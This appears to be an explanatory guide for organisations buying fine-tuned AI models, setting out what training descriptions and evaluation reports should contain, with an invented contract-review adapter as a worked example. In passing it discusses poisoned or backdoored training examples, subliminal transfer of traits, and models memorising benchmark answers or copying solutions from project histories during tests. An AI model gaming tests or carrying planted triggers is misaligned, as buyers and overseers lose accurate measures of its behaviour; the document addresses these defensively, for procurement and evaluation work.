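| Datasets | For each one: source, number of examples, dates, licence and any personal data | Do the data suit our work, and could they cause legal trouble? |
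| Synthetic data | Which model generated it, in which version, and what share of the total it makes up | What could have come across from another model? |
| Filtering and labelling | The rules, how much they removed, and who or what wrote the labels | Who could have added bad examples, and what would have caught them? |
| Objective or reward | What the training made more frequent and what it penalised | What might the model overdo? |
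| Customer data | Whether the vendor trained on customers' material, whose, and on what terms | Could our documents reach another customer? |
| Intended changes | Behaviour that should differ from the base, and behaviour that should not | What should we test? |
| Known gaps | Everything unknown, unrecorded or withheld | What risk are we accepting? |

### Why lineage comes first

The description should name the base model, because all the other fields describe changes to that model and a buyer can't interpret them without knowing which one it is. The buyer also needs the name to find out which licence applies and which country's developer produced most of the weights.

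A developer found out partly by luck that Cursor's Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that Cursor's previous model had blocked the kind of interception the developer used, and that the company soon blocked it again. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it a mistake not to have named Kimi at launch. VentureBeat also questions, but does not settle, whether Cursor had met the attribution terms of Kimi's licence at launch. A customer who did not know the base model could not have raised that question.

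Cursor's first explanation was also unclear. It put Kimi's share at about a quarter, which eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) describes as a share of computing and The Decoder describes as a share of pretraining. These are different quantities, and neither measures how much of the model's behaviour comes from Kimi.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the same month, gives a much better account of the lineage. It identifies the base as Kimi K2.5, with 1.04 trillion weights, and describes the later steps in order. Cursor continued the pretraining on code, first with shorter texts and then with longer ones, added a short round of worked examples, and then applied reinforcement learning to all the weights. The report describes the data for the continued pretraining as "a large code-dominated data mix", which is too vague to check. *Cursor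 Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article about the successor, Composer 2.5, lists the additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed. A vendor can name its base in one line, so refusing to do so even in confidence is harder to excuse than giving few details about the data.

A vendor can also be mistaken about its model's lineage. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced the lineage of 15 model families through their technical reports. They recorded every earlier model, dataset, benchmark, website or online AI service that fed into each family, and found 2,778 distinct dependencies, some nine steps removed from the finished model. The largest map, for the open model family OLMo 3, contains 681 items.

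The developers of OLMo 3 avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of Llama's more restrictive licence. But they trained on prompts from the OpenThoughts3 dataset, which includes prompts from another dataset, Big-Math, and Llama 3.1 had rewritten those prompts. Hong and colleagues call this a potential licence violation. Whether Llama's terms extend that far is a legal question, but the developers' precaution covered only their immediate sources. In another case, Anthropic found that Claude 4 was repeating falsehoods that Claude 3 had generated, because the company had accidentally collected the older model's outputs from the web.

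Some ancestors are not identified. Apple's report on its on-device model mentions a teacher model without naming it, and 14 of the 15 maps contain at least one unnamed source. The maps probably miss other dependencies, because the researchers read only one text for each item. They also cover large model families with published reports, so a small vendor's adapter could well have a shorter ancestry that is less well documented.

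Buyers don't need 681 entries from an adapter vendor. The researchers stopped tracing a branch when they reached a website, an online AI service, an unknown item or another foundation model, which would have its own map. A vendor can follow the same rule by listing everything it used directly, tracing each dataset back to one of those stopping points, and marking where it could trace no further.

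### What a derivative can inherit from its base's documentation

For the pretraining, a fine-tuner can refer the buyer to the base developer's documentation, but only part of that documentation still applies.

Facts about how the base model was developed before the vendor received it, such as its pretraining sources, their dates and how the developer filtered them, also apply to the fine-tuned model. The base model's licence conditions still need checking too, because the vendor has built on the licensed weights. Refusal rates, benchmark scores and known weaknesses reported for the base model cannot be assumed to apply, because fine-tuning may have changed its behaviour. Claims that something is absent cannot be assumed to apply either. For example, "The training data contain no personal information" can be true of the base model but false of the fine-tuned model once the vendor adds its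 own data.

The reference also has to identify the right release. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored the documentation of 41 base-model releases against 24 yes-or-no requirements about pretraining. They counted an earlier document towards a release's score only if the developer had stated that the document still applied. In 24 comparisons of a release with the next in its family, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times.

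Meta's report on the first Llama model listed the data sources by name, with the proportion drawn from each. The reports for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 have no equivalent list, so a vendor that builds on Llama 3.1 and cites "the Llama paper" for its data sources may be describing a different model. A total score can stay the same even when a later report leaves out information that an earlier one included. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3 gained three items and lost three, including the list of other models it depended on.

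A lower score means that a reader can't tell an unchanged procedure from an omitted one. As Islam and Zaman point out, the developer has not necessarily withdrawn a document or changed its practice. The vendor can resolve the ambiguity by naming the exact document and stating that it applies to the base version in the product, if the base developer has confirmed that it does.

The base model's developer may have published little about pretraining for the vendor to pass on. Of the 27 open-weight releases in the sample, 23 gave the size of the pretraining data, but only five met the requirement on how the developer had acquired the data. The 27 averaged about 5 points out of 24. The 14 releases whose developers had also published substantial training code and data averaged 16, partly because published code and data earn points. A buyer who needs to know about pretraining has to consider this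 when the vendor chooses a base, because the fine-tuner cannot recover the missing information later.

Even where the information exists, a buyer may have to follow several links to find it. Only six of the instruction-tuned models in the *ES-Trace* audit had any training datasets listed, and for five of those the list covered only data used after pretraining. Xu, Wang and Tan followed the links from those five to their base models and found pretraining data listed for four, after one to three steps. The fifth, a Granite model from IBM, was listed as its own base. The vendor should follow these links once and give the buyer the result.

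### The vendor's own data and rewards

The vendor should describe each dataset separately, because a total of 100,000 examples could hide a few hundred from an unknown contributor, which is enough for a backdoor. The vendor should also state how often the training drew on each dataset, since developers can give some examples more weight than others. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that representative data are neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because a developer can give extra weight to a small group's examples, or lose the benefit of a balanced dataset through other training choices.

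The vendor should name every model that influenced the training, including those that didn't write any of the data. Hong and colleagues distinguish several ways a model can do this: it can generate examples, label them, filter them by quality, screen out prohibited content, rank answers for preference training, or serve as the teacher in distillation. The names matter because a model can pass on a trait that no reader would find in the text, an effect called subliminal learning. They also matter for legal reasons. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, although Shen and colleagues note that such restrictions face legal challenges.

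The entry on labelling should state who wrote or checked the examples, what instructions they followed and what they were paid. Public buyers with labour standards may need the pay information, but they will seldom find it. About 85% of the models in the *ES-Trace* audit had no evidence on working conditions, even in the linked documents. Developers can disclose pay, as the paper on StarCoder does by reporting a rate of $7.30 an hour for the people who labelled the data.

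When the vendor used reinforcement learning, the reward is the most informative part of the description. Cursor rewarded Composer 2 for correct and concise code, for coding style and for the way it communicated. It penalised poor use of tools, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. During training, the model sometimes began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal and ignore its other tools. Cursor occasionally added further rewards in response to such behaviour. It also subtracted a penalty for effort:

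C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted total of the text, tool calls and turns that the model used on a task, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With illustrative values of k = 1 and q = 0.5, which are not Cursor's, an attempt with x = 3 loses 2 points, x = 8 loses 4 and x = 15 loses 6. The first 3 units of effort add as much penalty as the 7 units between 8 and 15, so the penalty discourages extra work most strongly on short tasks. A buyer who knows this can test whether the model skips useful checks on small jobs.

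The vendor should state, yes or no, whether it trained on customer data. Vendors understandably want training tasks that resemble their customers' work. Cursor, for example, trained Composer 2 in environments that imitate real sessions in its editor, which is different from training on customers' sessions. A phrase such as "real-world data" could mean either. If the vendor did train on customer data, the description should cover whose data it used, what those customers agreed to and whether a customer can refuse.

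The list of intended changes gives the buyer a standard for judging the result. If the vendor writes "no change to refusals", the buyer knows to compare the fine-tuned model's refusals with the base model's, and the vendor will find it harder to claim later that a change was intended.

### How much of the data a buyer needs to see

Shen and colleagues divide data transparency into levels, from written descriptions to the data themselves. They wrote about public regulation, but the levels apply equally well to a private purchase.

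| Level | What the vendor provides | What it allows a buyer to decide | What the buyer still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset description | Sources, size, processing, and whether the data include personal, copyrighted or synthetic material | Whether the data suit the task, and whether personal data rule the product out | That the description is true and complete |
| 1b. Supply-chain facts | How and when someone collected the data, consent, licences, data suppliers, workers' pay | Whether the buyer's legal and labour rules allow the purchase | The same, and the model's outputs reveal nothing about consent or pay |
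| 2a. Membership queries | A yes or no on whether a given document is in the data | Whether the buyer's own documents, or a test set, went into the training | That the vendor searched the dataset it really used |
| 2b. Samples | Some of the records, or the prompts that generated them | Whether the examples are any good and, if the sample is large and random, whether they are representative | That the vendor did not pick the best ones |
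| 2c. Full access | The whole dataset for one or more stages | Any of the above, by direct inspection | That the vendor trained on this dataset and no other |

Membership queries, about whether particular text was in the training data, need a definition of a match. A vendor that searches only for exact wording will miss paraphrases and translations, so a useful answer includes the search method as well as the result.

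A sample of the training data helps a buyer judge its quality but is a poor way to rule out sabotage. If a share f of the records is bad, a random sample of n records contains at least one bad record with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. A buyer who reads 300 randomly chosen records has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one careless label if 1% of the dataset has them. If an attacker has placed 100 poisoned examples among 100,000, the chance of seeing at least one is about 26%, and the buyer would still have to recognise it as poisoned.

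For an ordinary business tool, it seems reasonable to require both kinds of written description in full, membership queries for the buyer's own documents and test sets, and a random sample drawn by the buyer's staff. Full access is worth the trouble when a mistake would be serious, and fine-tuning datasets are often small enough to make it practical.

Shen and colleagues identify three gaps that can make disclosure rules ineffective. One is the specification gap, between a rule's purpose and the information it requires. For example, a person who wants to know whether their own data went into a model needs a membership query, but none of the current policies that Shen and colleagues reviewed mandates one. Buyers can make the same mistake if they are worried about poisoning but ask only for a list of dataset names, because the risk depends on who could add examples.

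The enforcement gap is the difference between what a rule requires and what anyone checks. Food labelling in the United States is an example. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and it later gave up random sampling. From 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. The statutory templates for AI training data could have the same problem. A private buyer is better placed because it can make access to the vendor's records a term of the contract.

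The impact gap is the gap between receiving information and acting on it. American home-loan borrowers can face 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm them without stopping predatory lending. Disclosure also changes little when every product on the market has the same fault. A procurement questionnaire has an impact gap if nobody uses the answers to reject or reprice anything, and vendors soon notice. Buyers can avoid this by deciding, before they send the questions, which answers would stop the purchase, lower the price or lead to another test. They can then drop any question that could never affect the decision, which also saves small vendors some work.

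These arguments rest on evidence from food, lending and privacy rules. Nobody has measured whether more precise questions lead to better purchases of AI models.

### What the standard formats hold

Most documents a vendor is likely to offer use one of four formats. Datasheets and model cards are written for people to read. SPDX and CycloneDX are machine-readable formats for bills of materials that were first made for ordinary software and later added fields for AI.

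| Information | Datasheet | Model card | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the file | Describes a dataset, not a model | Name, version and date | Version and hash | Version and hash |
| Base model | None | A "base model" field on Hugging Face | A link from a model to its ancestor | A list of ancestors under "pedigree" |
| Datasets | Its main subject: contents, collection, cleaning, permitted uses, upkeep | A section on training data, often brief | Size, collection process, known bias, sensitive personal data | Contents, classification, sensitive data, who governs them |
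| Training method | None | Algorithms and settings, in prose | Training information in free text, plus settings | Type of learning, such as supervised or reinforcement |
| Limits | Errors, gaps and unsuitable uses | Intended uses, caveats and recommendations | A field for limitations | Technical limitations and trade-offs |

No single format is enough for a fine-tuned model. A datasheet has by far the most detail on data collection and cleaning, but a vendor needs one for each dataset and something else to connect them to the model. The machine-readable formats are strongest on identity and lineage, where an exact name and a hash are better than a paragraph. None of the four formats has a dedicated place for the changes a vendor intended to make to the base model's behaviour, or for a full account of any reward used in training, so the vendor has to describe those in prose.

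A completed bill of materials is also only as reliable as its source. Xu, Wang and Tan cite an earlier study of software that generates these files from model cards. The study attributed 99.18% of the missing fields to information that was absent from the card or was in a part the software did not use. In Xu, Wang and Tan's own example, OWASP's generator found the technical paper for an OLMo 2 model but reported the model's energy consumption as missing, although the paper gives it as 131 megawatt-hours. A buyer given such a file should ask whether a person filled it in from training records or a program copied it from the card.

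### A worked example

Suppose a law firm is considering LexiReview, an adapter that reviews contracts. The product, the models and all the figures are invented. The vendor's website has this description:

> LexiReview is a state-of-the-art contract-review model built on a leading open-source foundation. We fine-tuned it on a large, carefully curated collection of legal documents from proprietary and public sources. Our experts apply rigorous filtering, and customer privacy is central to everything we do.

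The firm asks for a better one and receives the following. The letters mark the differences.

> This description covers LexiReview 2.3, dated 4 May 2026. The delivery note gives the file's full hash (a). LexiReview is a rank-16 LoRA adapter for Alder 8B Instruct, version 1.2, and we have not tested it with any other version (b). We trained it on worked examples and then on preferences, and merged no other model into it (c). The worked examples are 18,400 contract clauses with review notes. We took 11,200 clauses from public company filings dated 2015 to 2024 and bought 7,200, dated 2018 to 2023, from a legal publisher under a licence that permits model training (d). Six contract lawyers wrote the notes for the publisher's clauses. Another model, Birch 70B version 3, wrote the notes for the filings, and a lawyer checked one in ten of these (e). A program removed the names of private individuals.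 We then read 500 randomly chosen clauses and found missed names in nine (f). For the preference training, the lawyers ranked 3,000 pairs of notes and favoured the note that identified more risks to the client (g). We used no customer documents (h). The adapter should flag one-sided liability, indemnity and termination clauses more often than the base model, and refuse harmful requests as often (i). We do not know which contracts the base developer used in pretraining. Our training data includes almost no contracts under Scots or Indian law. We have withheld the publisher's name but will give it under a confidentiality agreement (j).

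| Mark | In the vague version | What the firm can do with the new version |
|---|---|---|
| a | A product name | Confirm that the description belongs to the file it received |
| b | "A leading open-source foundation" | Read the base's licence and documentation, and load the adapter on the right version |
| c | "Fine-tuned" | Ask for the records of two specific training steps |
| d | "Large, carefully curated collection" | Judge whether filings resemble its own contracts, and ask to see the publisher's licence |
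| e | Nothing | Check the terms for using Birch's output, and ask about the unchecked notes |
| f | "Rigorous filtering" | Estimate how many names remain |
| g | Nothing | Test for needless warnings |
| h | "Customer privacy is central" | Put a plain statement into the contract |
| i | "State-of-the-art" | Compare the adapter with its base on three clause types and on refusals |
| j | Nothing | Decide whether the gaps matter for its clients |

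The second description raises more concerns for the firm than the first. A lawyer checked only one in ten of Birch's 11,200 notes, so 10,080 of the 18,400 examples, or 55%, rely on another model's notes that no lawyer checked. Nine missed names in 500 clauses suggest that about 330 clauses in the whole dataset still contain a name. The lawyers' preference for notes that identify more risks may also have taught the model to flag risks that don't exist, which the firm would have to spend time checking on every contract.

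The firm can confirm the hash and the adapter's rank from the file in a few minutes. The file has no record of the lawyer's one-in-ten check, so if the firm plans to rely on that check, it should ask for the review log.

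## What an evaluation report should contain

The law firm in the LexiReview example now knows how the vendor trained the adapter, but not how well the adapter reviews contracts. Suppose the vendor adds that LexiReview "scores 82% on contract review". Many vendors offer less, since over half of the completed FactSheets had no performance results, but the firm can't do much with this score. It could come from an earlier checkpoint or an easy set of clauses, and the base model might also score 82%.

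### The fields of an evaluation report

Changing the checkpoint, the test set or the evaluation harness can change a model's score, so the report has to describe all three. It also has to describe the choices the vendor made before settling on the published score.

| Field | What an adequate entry contains | What a missing entry can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Hash of the tested file, exact base version, numerical precision | The score belongs to a different file |
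| Test set | Name, version, number of items, how someone chose them, any items removed | The items are easy, faulty or unlike the buyer's work |
| Metric | The exact scoring rule, and the person, program or model that applied it | The number measures something else |
| Harness | Software version, full prompts, tools, handling of long conversations, limits on time and text | The buyer's own set-up will perform differently |
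| Sampling settings | Temperature (how much randomness goes into each answer), reasoning effort, attempts per item | The vendor counted the best of several attempts |
| Runs and uncertainty | Number of full runs, how the vendor combined them, margin of error | The difference is within the range of chance |
| Base model's results | The same tests under the same conditions, with counts of items gained and lost | Fine-tuning made something worse |
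| Selection | How many checkpoints, prompts and settings the vendor tried first | The published score was the luckiest |
| Overlap | How the vendor searched for test items in its training data, what it found, and the score without them | The model had seen the answers |
| Tester | Who ran the test, who paid, and who could stop publication | The tester had an interest in the result |
| Failures | Every test the vendor ran, crashes and time-outs, and a sample of wrong answers | The vendor published only its successes |

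The report should define its metric with particular care, because a word such as "accuracy" can have several meanings. LexiReview's 82% might be the share of risky clauses that it flagged, or the share of its flags that were correct. A model that flags every clause would score 100% on the first measure but be useless to a lawyer.

### How much the harness can change a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. In September 2026 the foundation that runs it tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, under two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model decides which notes to keep as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives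 the score and the cost of the run at six levels of reasoning effort, including these four (costs to the nearest $1,000):

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

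With reasoning switched off, the model scored 34 points higher under OpenAI's features than it did at maximum effort under the Standard harness.

OpenAI had already found part of the reason with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model gradually lost its record of earlier moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

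Both of Astra's scores are correct, but they serve different purposes. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the adapter to see what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. The higher score is more relevant to a buyer who will use OpenAI's service with those features switched on, while a buyer who will connect the model to in-house software that discards old messages may get something closer to the lower one.

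Mixing results from different harnesses leads to false comparisons. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol spread widely, including through TNW's own coverage, although only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. A vendor of a small adapter could make the same mistake by testing its product in a harness it has refined for months and copying the base model's score from its developer's website.

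### Faulty test items

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model receives the code and a description of a fault, and it passes if its repair satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI made the set in 2024 by having three experts review each candidate problem. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know why progress had slowed.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a detail that the description never mentioned, such as a new function's name, and so rejected working repairs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody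 had asked for. The 59.4% applies only to the problems the model struggled with, but it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 problems, so most of its remaining failures could be on faulty problems.

In the same article, OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but it later audited that set too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review led by software agents found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones (27.4%), and human engineers found 249 (34.1%). The best models had reached 80.3%, which means they failed about 144 tasks. Even if all those failures were on the 200 tasks found by the agent-led review, a model with that score must have passed at least 56 of the 200. Some of those passes are probably undeserved, because the faults include tests too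 weak to notice an incomplete repair. The human reviewers assigned that fault to 9.4% of the benchmark, and the software agents assigned it to 4.1%.

OpenAI sells coding models, so it may prefer to blame the test when they fail, but it published examples that other engineers can check. The audits are useful to a buyer mainly as examples of how to check a test. The SWE-bench Verified audit started from a model's failures, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict but a poor way to find ones that are too lenient, so someone should also read a sample of the passes. A vendor that removes faulty items should remove them for both the base and the fine-tuned model, list them, and give the scores with and without them. The same applies to a vendor's private test set, which has probably had far less scrutiny than SWE-bench.

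### The same tests on the base model

The vendor should run every test on the base model too, using the same harness and settings. The comparison should include tests of things the vendor did not mean to change. Suppose LexiReview's vendor supplies these results (all invented):

| Test | Alder 8B Instruct alone | With LexiReview |
|---|---|---|
| Risky clauses correctly flagged, of 200 | 156 (78%) | 164 (82%) |
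| Harmless clauses wrongly flagged, of 200 | 14 (7%) | 36 (18%) |
| Harmful requests answered, of 330 | 2 (0.6%) | 21 (6.4%) |

A report with only the first row would make the adapter look good. The other two rows show that it also raises many more false alarms and that its refusals have weakened, although the vendor said they should not. The firm might have expected the false alarms from the way the lawyers ranked the training examples.

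The vendor should also test the base model with a prompt that explains the expected format and task, since the adapter learns these in training and the base model can get them only from the prompt. If a page of clear instructions brings the base model to 82%, the firm may not need the adapter. The vendor can report this as an extra run, next to the one with identical prompts.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) takes the idea of equal preparation further by giving every model the same training for a task before the test. Benchmarks often rank the same models in contradictory orders, even when they are meant to measure similar skills, but the rankings agreed much better after this training. This suggests that ordinary scores partly reflect how much practice each model has had with a kind of question. Requiring such training from every small vendor would be too much,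 but a buyer choosing between two base models for its own fine-tuning could reasonably do it.

### What 200 items can settle

LexiReview's 4-point gain on risky clauses may be luck. If someone had drawn a different 200 clauses from the same kinds of contract, both scores would have come out slightly differently. For two scores p₁ and p₂ on separate samples of n items each, the 95% margin on the difference is

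1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With scores of 0.82 and 0.78 on 200 items, the 95% margin of error on the difference is 7.8 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 12.

The formula doesn't account for the fact that both models reviewed the same clauses. Suppose both got the same 144 right and the same 24 wrong, while LexiReview caught 20 that the base had missed and missed 12 that the base had caught. Only those 32 clauses distinguish the models. If the models were equally good, each of the 32 would be a coin toss, and 32 tosses split 20 to 12 or more unevenly about 22% of the time. Accounting for the shared clauses shrinks the margin to 5.5 points, which is still wider than the 4-point gain.

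If LexiReview had instead gained 10 clauses and lost only 2, the scores would still be 82% and 78%, but the result would be convincing, because chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 4% of the time. The report therefore needs the counts of items gained and lost as well as the two scores.

If the true rates are 10% of clauses gained and 6% lost, the vendor would need about 780 clauses for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running the same 200 clauses five times is not a substitute, because repeated runs average out the randomness in the model's answers but add no new contracts. A vendor that treats five runs as 1,000 separate items would calculate a margin of 3.5 points and wrongly report that its 4-point gain was larger than chance would explain.

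AI 800-3, a report from the American standards agency NIST, makes a related distinction between a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions and its generalised accuracy, which is its accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. The report uses a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and separates the sources of variation, and demonstrates it on 22 leading AI models and three common benchmarks. A buyer almost always wants the generalised figure, but no formula can supply it if the test clauses come from American filings and the firm works on Scottish leases.

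The firm has much stronger evidence for the two losses in the table than for the gain in LexiReview's intended task. Even with margins calculated by the cruder formula for separate samples, false alarms rose by 11 points, give or take about 6, and harmful answers rose by 5.8 points, give or take about 3.

Detecting rare failures requires large tests. If a model refuses all of 100 harmful requests, a true failure rate of 3% is still plausible, because a model with that rate would pass the whole test about once in 20 attempts. As a rule of thumb, after no failures in n trials, the rate could still be as high as 3/n. A report of "no harmful answers" should therefore include the number of requests and some description of their variety.

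### The best of ten checkpoints

Training produces many checkpoints, and a vendor ships one that scores well. If the vendor advertises the same score it used to choose that checkpoint, the score will be too high an estimate of the model's performance.

Suppose a vendor has ten checkpoints, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests them on 200 items. Each score has a standard error of about 2.8 points (√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028). The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best checkpoint will therefore score about 84.4% on average, which is roughly 4 points above its true accuracy and as large as LexiReview's entire advantage over its base.

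Checkpoints from one training run usually make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation from reporting only the best checkpoint's score. If any two of the ten checkpoints disagree on 16% of the items, as LexiReview and its base do, the expected inflation is about 3 points. Trying several prompts or reasoning settings and reporting the best result also inflates the score. ARC Prize avoided this problem by publishing Astra's results at all six reasoning levels, including the odd result that low effort did worse than none on the Standard harness.

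A vendor with enough test items can easily avoid selection bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set and reporting the score on another that it has not used for any decision. If it has only one set, it should at least state how many checkpoints it tried, so that the buyer can allow for the bias.

### Testing the delivered form

The vendor should test the same file that the buyer will run. Many vendors develop an adapter at 16-bit precision, then merge it into the base model and quantise the result to 4 bits. The adapter's changes to the weights are often small compared with the gaps between 4-bit values. If those values are 0.010 apart and the adapter changes a weight by 0.002, the weight will round to the same value as before about four times in five, and will otherwise move a full step. The change is preserved on average, but rounding adds considerable noise. The effect on contract review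 could be negligible or serious, and the vendor can't know which without rerunning the tests on the quantised model.

The vendor should test refusals and accuracy with the system prompt it ships, and the report should include that prompt in full. The experiments on subliminal learning showed that a trait can appear under one system prompt and almost vanish under another, so if the buyer plans to replace the prompt, the scores are only a first estimate of how the model will behave.

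In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) advise developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change to the model's training data, later training, architecture, tools or release method. They list quantisation, distillation and merging among the changes that a safety assessment of open weights must consider. They wrote for developers of the most capable open models, but the rule works just as well for adapter vendors. Every new hash should have either new results or a sentence explaining why the old ones still apply.

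### Overlap between training and test data

OpenAI also found signs that models had memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description did not call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. The researchers then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the official repair or exact details of the problem text for some tasks.

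This kind of questioning can show that a model has seen a test item, but it can't rule that out, because a model may fail to recite an item it has seen. The vendor can search the training data it holds directly, so it should do so and report the result. This is little work for a fine-tuner. Comparing 200 test clauses with LexiReview's 18,400 training clauses takes 3.68 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do quickly.

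An adequate entry on overlap between training and test data states what counted as a match (for example, any shared run of 13 words), whether the vendor also checked for paraphrases, how many test items matched, and the scores without those items. Suppose LexiReview's vendor finds that 30 of the 200 test clauses also appear in the adapter's training filings. LexiReview got 29 of those 30 right, and the base model got 22. On the other 170 clauses, LexiReview got 135 right (79.4%) and the base model got 134 (78.8%). Seven of LexiReview's eight extra correct answers therefore came from clauses in its training data.

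A count of matching items reveals almost nothing about the rest of a dataset, so vendors can't easily object that reporting it would expose trade secrets. A vendor might more reasonably object that it can't search the base model's pretraining data, in which case it should say so. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the base still helps, since both start with whatever the base has memorised. The comparison is imperfect, though, because further training may make the fine-tuned model more likely to use that material.

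A model can also find the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. The harness entry should therefore list the files and websites the model could access.

Test makers can reduce overlap with training data by keeping their questions private. In July 2026, NIST opened a programme that tests models on datasets it withholds from the models' developers. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, organisations can submit models for testing, or contribute a dataset and learn how leading models perform on it. The first tasks are for models that handle images as well as text, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so most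 business buyers won't find a relevant result there for some time.

### What official guidance covers

In January 2026 NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations, which are tests that software can run and score. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's three parts: choosing the objective and benchmark, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The guide is voluntary and mainly for technical staff, but NIST also asked for comments from people who read evaluation reports, including procurement specialists.

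Several of the draft's recommendations correspond to fields in the table above. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language summary of the draft, mentions recording the temperature and reasoning effort, and setting a fixed budget so that no model wins by using unlimited computing. One example is a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The draft also recommends canary strings, which are unique sequences of characters that a test maker puts in its files. Developers can use them to filter the files out of their training data, and testers can check whether a model recognises the sequence. They work only if developers filter for them and nobody copies the questions without the string.

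A vendor could follow AI 800-2 at a buyer's request and still report nothing about refusals. Official guidance has concentrated on capability benchmarks, where the methods are most settled. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes safeguard tests, even automatable ones such as refusal tests. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for tests of agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). Buyers therefore need to add their own requirement that the vendor test refusals before and after fine-tuning.

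### What base developers have tested

For most open-weight models, the base developer's safety testing, which a vendor may cite, is unlikely to cover what happens after fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (RAND, 2026), Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that most evaluation practices were designed for models that stay on the developer's own machines and miss risks specific to open weights. They proposed approaches suited to open weights and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family satisfied approaches 1 to 4, and most satisfied none. The count shows how uncommon such testing is, but RAND's summary doesn't name the family or define the four approaches, so it can't serve as a checklist.

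*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported deliberately fine-tuning it to be harmful before release to see what an attacker could obtain. Cost is one obstacle to this kind of testing. An attack on a released model may take minutes and tens of dollars, but testing every possible modification would take far more computing than any developer can pay for.

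The gpt-oss tests also show how much a report should disclose about its testers. OpenAI ran the tests itself and asked outside reviewers to criticise the method. One reviewer, the research organisation METR, made 17 recommendations. OpenAI stated in the model card that it had adopted nine, and it gave METR its reasons for rejecting the others. METR (2025) judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of its most urgent points. This arrangement is weaker than an independent test because OpenAI decided which advice to follow, but readers can see what the reviewers recommended and how much of it OpenAI adopted. An adapter vendor could do this on a small scale by paying an outside engineer to criticise its test plan and publishing the criticism with the results.

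The buyer needs to know how this vendor's training changed the base model, perhaps by accident. Attack tests would not show this, because they measure what someone could do to the base model on purpose.

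## How far benchmark results can replace an account of the training

Many vendors would prefer to supply a thorough evaluation report without describing how they trained the model. A buyer may reasonably wonder what it would lose by accepting this.

### The case for relying on tests

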